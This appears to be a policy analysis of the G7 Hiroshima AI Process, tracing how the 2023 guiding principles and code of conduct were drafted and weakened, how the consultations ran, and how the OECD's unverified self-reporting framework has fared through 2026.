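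These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a firm has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since some may have done the same work without them.

Two researchers scored every indicator independently and at first agreed on only about 76% of them, partly because the commitments were so ambiguous. This ambiguity matters for the G7 because the ministers' ten items have no explanation under them, while each commitment the researchers scored had a paragraph or more.

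Public reporting, the subject of item c, has since worsened by at least one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the criteria changed in 2025 and four companies entered for the first time. Meta, one of the original seven signatories, dropped from 60 to 31.

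## Which of the statement's promises were kept?

The ministers delivered on time the written guidance they had promised in September 2023. The leaders received the principles and code of conduct for developers in October, and the ministers completed the wider policy framework on 1 December. Their record on consultation is weaker, because the public had only a week or two to comment. The ministers made no provision for monitoring in September. The G7 has since added a reporting system, but organisations describe their own conduct and the OECD publishes their reports without checking them.

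### From ten principles to eleven

On 13 October 2023, the G7 released its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which contained eleven principles (Covington, 2023). The September list had only ten points. The eleventh, on data, first appears in the October draft, which some secondary accounts misdate to September. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the finished principles and the code of conduct on 30 October.

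The table compares the September list with the final text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. It leaves out the items on public reporting and on AI for global challenges, which barely changed.

| Subject | September list | Final October principles |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Safety measures before release | Finding, evaluating and reducing risks "across the AI lifecycle" |
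| Problems after release | "Endeavor" to find and reduce vulnerabilities | No "endeavor"; adds incidents and patterns of misuse, "where appropriate" |
| Information sharing | Responsible sharing | Adds reporting of incidents |
| Risk management policies | Develop and disclose | Develop, implement and disclose |
| Security | Cybersecurity and insider threats | Adds physical security |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other techniques | "Reliable" techniques, "where technically feasible" |
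| Research | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks |
| Technical standards | "Alignment with" recognised standards | "Adoption" of standards, "where appropriate" |
| Data | No item; copyright and data protection left for later | New eleventh principle on data inputs, personal data and intellectual property |

The change to risk management matters most. A developer could have met the September wording with a safety review shortly before release, but the October wording also covers development and use after release. The G7 also added a short explanation under each principle. Under the first, it asks for both internal and "independent external" testing, which the ministers had not mentioned in September.

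The G7 edited the draft again between 13 and 30 October, and several of the edits weakened it. The draft said that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights". The G7 dropped those words, although it kept a warning about "substantial risks" to human rights. The draft also said that hidden data marking the origin of AI-generated content should carry no information about the user, but the final version says only that the data "need not" include it.

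The eleventh principle was weakened the most. The draft called for "data input controls and audits", and developers were to commit to safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material before and during training. The final heading mentions personal data and intellectual property but not audits, and the explanation covers data quality, bias, openness about training data and obeying the law. The principle therefore gives a publisher whose articles end up in a training set nothing that national law did not already provide. Strictly speaking, the ministers still kept their promise, which was only to "continue to consider" copyright and data protection.

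### The code brings back the specific dangers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and turns each of the eleven principles into an "action" with more detail. In the code, the G7 restored the White House's list of specific dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that train other models. When developers test a system, they commit to pay attention, "as appropriate", to all of these and to:

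- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights;
- chain reactions that could harm a whole city or community.

The code also makes some of the vaguest September items more specific. "Robust" security now includes keeping a model's weights in a secure environment with limited access. Under the code, developers might run bounty schemes or contests for outsiders to find flaws after release. The G7 had cut environmental risk from the research principle, but the detail under action 8 includes "environmental and climate impacts".

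Some commitments are stronger than others. Developers "commit" to consider weapons risks, but the G7 only encourages them to adopt copyright safeguards. If a test reveals one of the listed dangers, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation", but the G7 named no result that should stop a release. It also still set no threshold for "the most advanced" systems that the code covers.

### December: the same principles for everyone

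The G7 ministers adopted the promised principles for all AI actors on 1 December as part of the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combines the OECD report, the principles, the code and the joint projects.

In the new text, the ministers repeated all eleven October principles word for word and asked everyone to apply them "when and as relevant and appropriate". They added a twelfth principle, that AI actors should improve their own and other people's digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. They also specified that users of open-source systems are not exempt.

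The ministers acknowledged that only developers can apply some elements, but did not say which. A hospital that rents a chatbot can watch for misuse and report incidents, but it can't secure model weights it doesn't hold. It has to work out for itself which of the eleven principles it can apply, and a small clinic is unlikely to do so. The professional services firm EY had asked for the principles to be sorted this way in its reply to the European Commission's *Survey on the Draft G7 Guiding Principles* (2023).

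The ministers had also called the framework a "living document." The principles and the code do not seem to have changed since 2023, and in November 2026 OECD staff were still linking to the original code.

### One week to comment

The European Commission ran its survey from Friday 13 October to lunchtime on Friday 20 October, ten days before the leaders welcomed the final text. Respondents could rate each principle from one to five, say what kind of monitoring they wanted and suggest changes in up to 3,000 characters. They saw the draft principles but no draft of the longer code.

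Mondaq's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* reports that American agencies, including the State and Commerce departments, also asked for comments. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* records that Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November. During the last six days of Japan's consultation, people were commenting on a draft that the leaders had already replaced. Those comments could still have influenced the December framework, but the eleven principles did not change in December.

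In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (Shrishak, 2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, responded to the EU survey by asking for several changes. Its main worry was that the principles would not let people harmed by an AI system complain to a regulator or go to court. The final texts do not address this. In 2025, Habuka and Socol de la Osa were still proposing that the G7 add redress mechanisms to the code.

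The council also wanted developers to withdraw a system from the market if they could not make it safe, but neither the principles nor the code contains such a duty. The council wanted developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, but the G7 wrote only of "incidents". It wanted the clause against harmful systems to become a separate principle, but the G7 left the clause in the introduction and softened it. The council supported the monitoring tools that the draft promised, and wanted national and international bodies to run them and publish regular reports. The G7 later met this last request in part.

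The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, did slightly better. Its *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023) called for heavier duties on larger companies, fair market access for small ones, sustainability and help with the shortage of AI skills. The G7 matched duties to risk instead of size, though its focus on "the most advanced" systems probably spares most small developers. The code included training for students and workers, and the research action included environmental impacts. The G7 did not address market access.

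The alliance's strongest complaint was that large developers disclaim warranties and liability, leaving the risk with the smaller firms that build products on their models. Under the code, developers should give those firms clear documentation. The documentation helps a small firm check what it is buying, but the firm still bears the loss if the model fails.

### From monitoring to self-reporting

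The G7 first addressed monitoring in the October draft, where it committed to "develop proposals" for tools to hold organisations accountable. The ministers repeated this commitment in December. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, they sought the OECD's help. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025.

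The first version had 39 questions under seven headings, including risk evaluation, security and incident management. Organisations could answer at any length, and the OECD put the answers online. It says on its website that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them.

The EU survey had offered respondents a choice between monitoring by a trusted international organisation, by national bodies, by self-assessment, or not at all. The G7 in effect chose self-assessment with an international publisher. EY had recommended adding independent checks for the riskiest systems. (EY sells such checks, so it was hardly a neutral party, but the point is sound.)

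On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which separates questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD also simplified the form for small companies and added questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Many answers now combine tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

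### Who reports and who does not

By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations, with 25 reports filed in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and, it appears, Google.

Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never reported. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Meta and Mistral among the 17 members of the task force that advised on the questionnaire, so both must have known about it. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not yet done so in 2026. No Chinese company has reported, probably because the OECD accepts reports only from countries that belong to it or to GPAI, or that adhere to its AI recommendation.

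More than 50 organisations, including Mistral and Amazon, pledged in May to use the new version. About twenty had done so by 19 November. The OECD's next full analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, so the others still have time.

Participation seems to depend partly on which government is promoting the scheme. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which started the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, ten of the 35 reports were French. Italy is an exception, because its presidency commissioned the framework but no Italian organisation has reported. No British organisation has reported either.

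### What the reports are worth

The most thorough outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people who work on AI and interviews with some of those involved. It found that filling in the form benefited companies internally by making staff clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps. The reports were much less useful to outsiders. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", and companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates.

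The questions were partly to blame, because many asked whether an organisation did something, not how. A company could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy and say no more. The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Microsoft filed 60 pages and Anthropic 10, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, though length is a poor measure of quality. Some large developers mainly linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change at any time. Bogen and colleagues noticed that the companies most able to give detail sometimes gave less of it.

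Version 2.0 fixes some of this. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight looked beyond the model to the tools, data and systems that an agent can reach. Such counts were hard to make from the first round. They still rely on what organisations say about themselves, and organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than those that don't.

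Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their study covered corporate documents in general, not these reports, but it suggests what companies leave out when they choose their own topics. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample included only publicly listed companies, so several leading developers were missing.

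Saeri and colleagues also describe how climate reporting began as voluntary and inconsistent, and how governments later made it compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This result is encouraging for disclosure as a method, but less so for the Hiroshima framework as it stands, because the British rule was mandatory and covered a figure that outsiders could compare.

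The Hiroshima reporting framework overlaps with the EU's binding rules for AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by the French safety centre CeSIA. About 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the framework cover topics that are also in the EU's AI Act or its accompanying code of practice, and 58% of those align at least partly. A company can therefore reuse its EU paperwork for a Hiroshima report, but the OECD explicitly rules out treating that report as proof of compliance with the EU rules. The reporting framework has not created the "presumption of conformity" that CSIS proposed in 2024.

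### The G7 in 2026

The G7 reaffirmed the process in 2026. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May, acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process and commended the revised reporting framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform". They did not mention the code of conduct by name. They also wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, where the 2023 texts had "safe, secure, and trustworthy". That change in wording may mean little, but the ministers gave more of the declaration to AI adoption and economic growth than to the process.

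The ministers also planned further talks among national experts on detecting AI-generated content, the only example of a joint research topic they had given in September 2023. The talks could improve a French open-source tool that combines several detectors.

Outreach beyond the G7 has grown. Japan launched a "Friends Group" of supporting governments in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, and by March 2026 the group had 66, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is one of the group's partner organisations. In 2025 it welcomed the first company reports as a step towards accountability and urged the G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.
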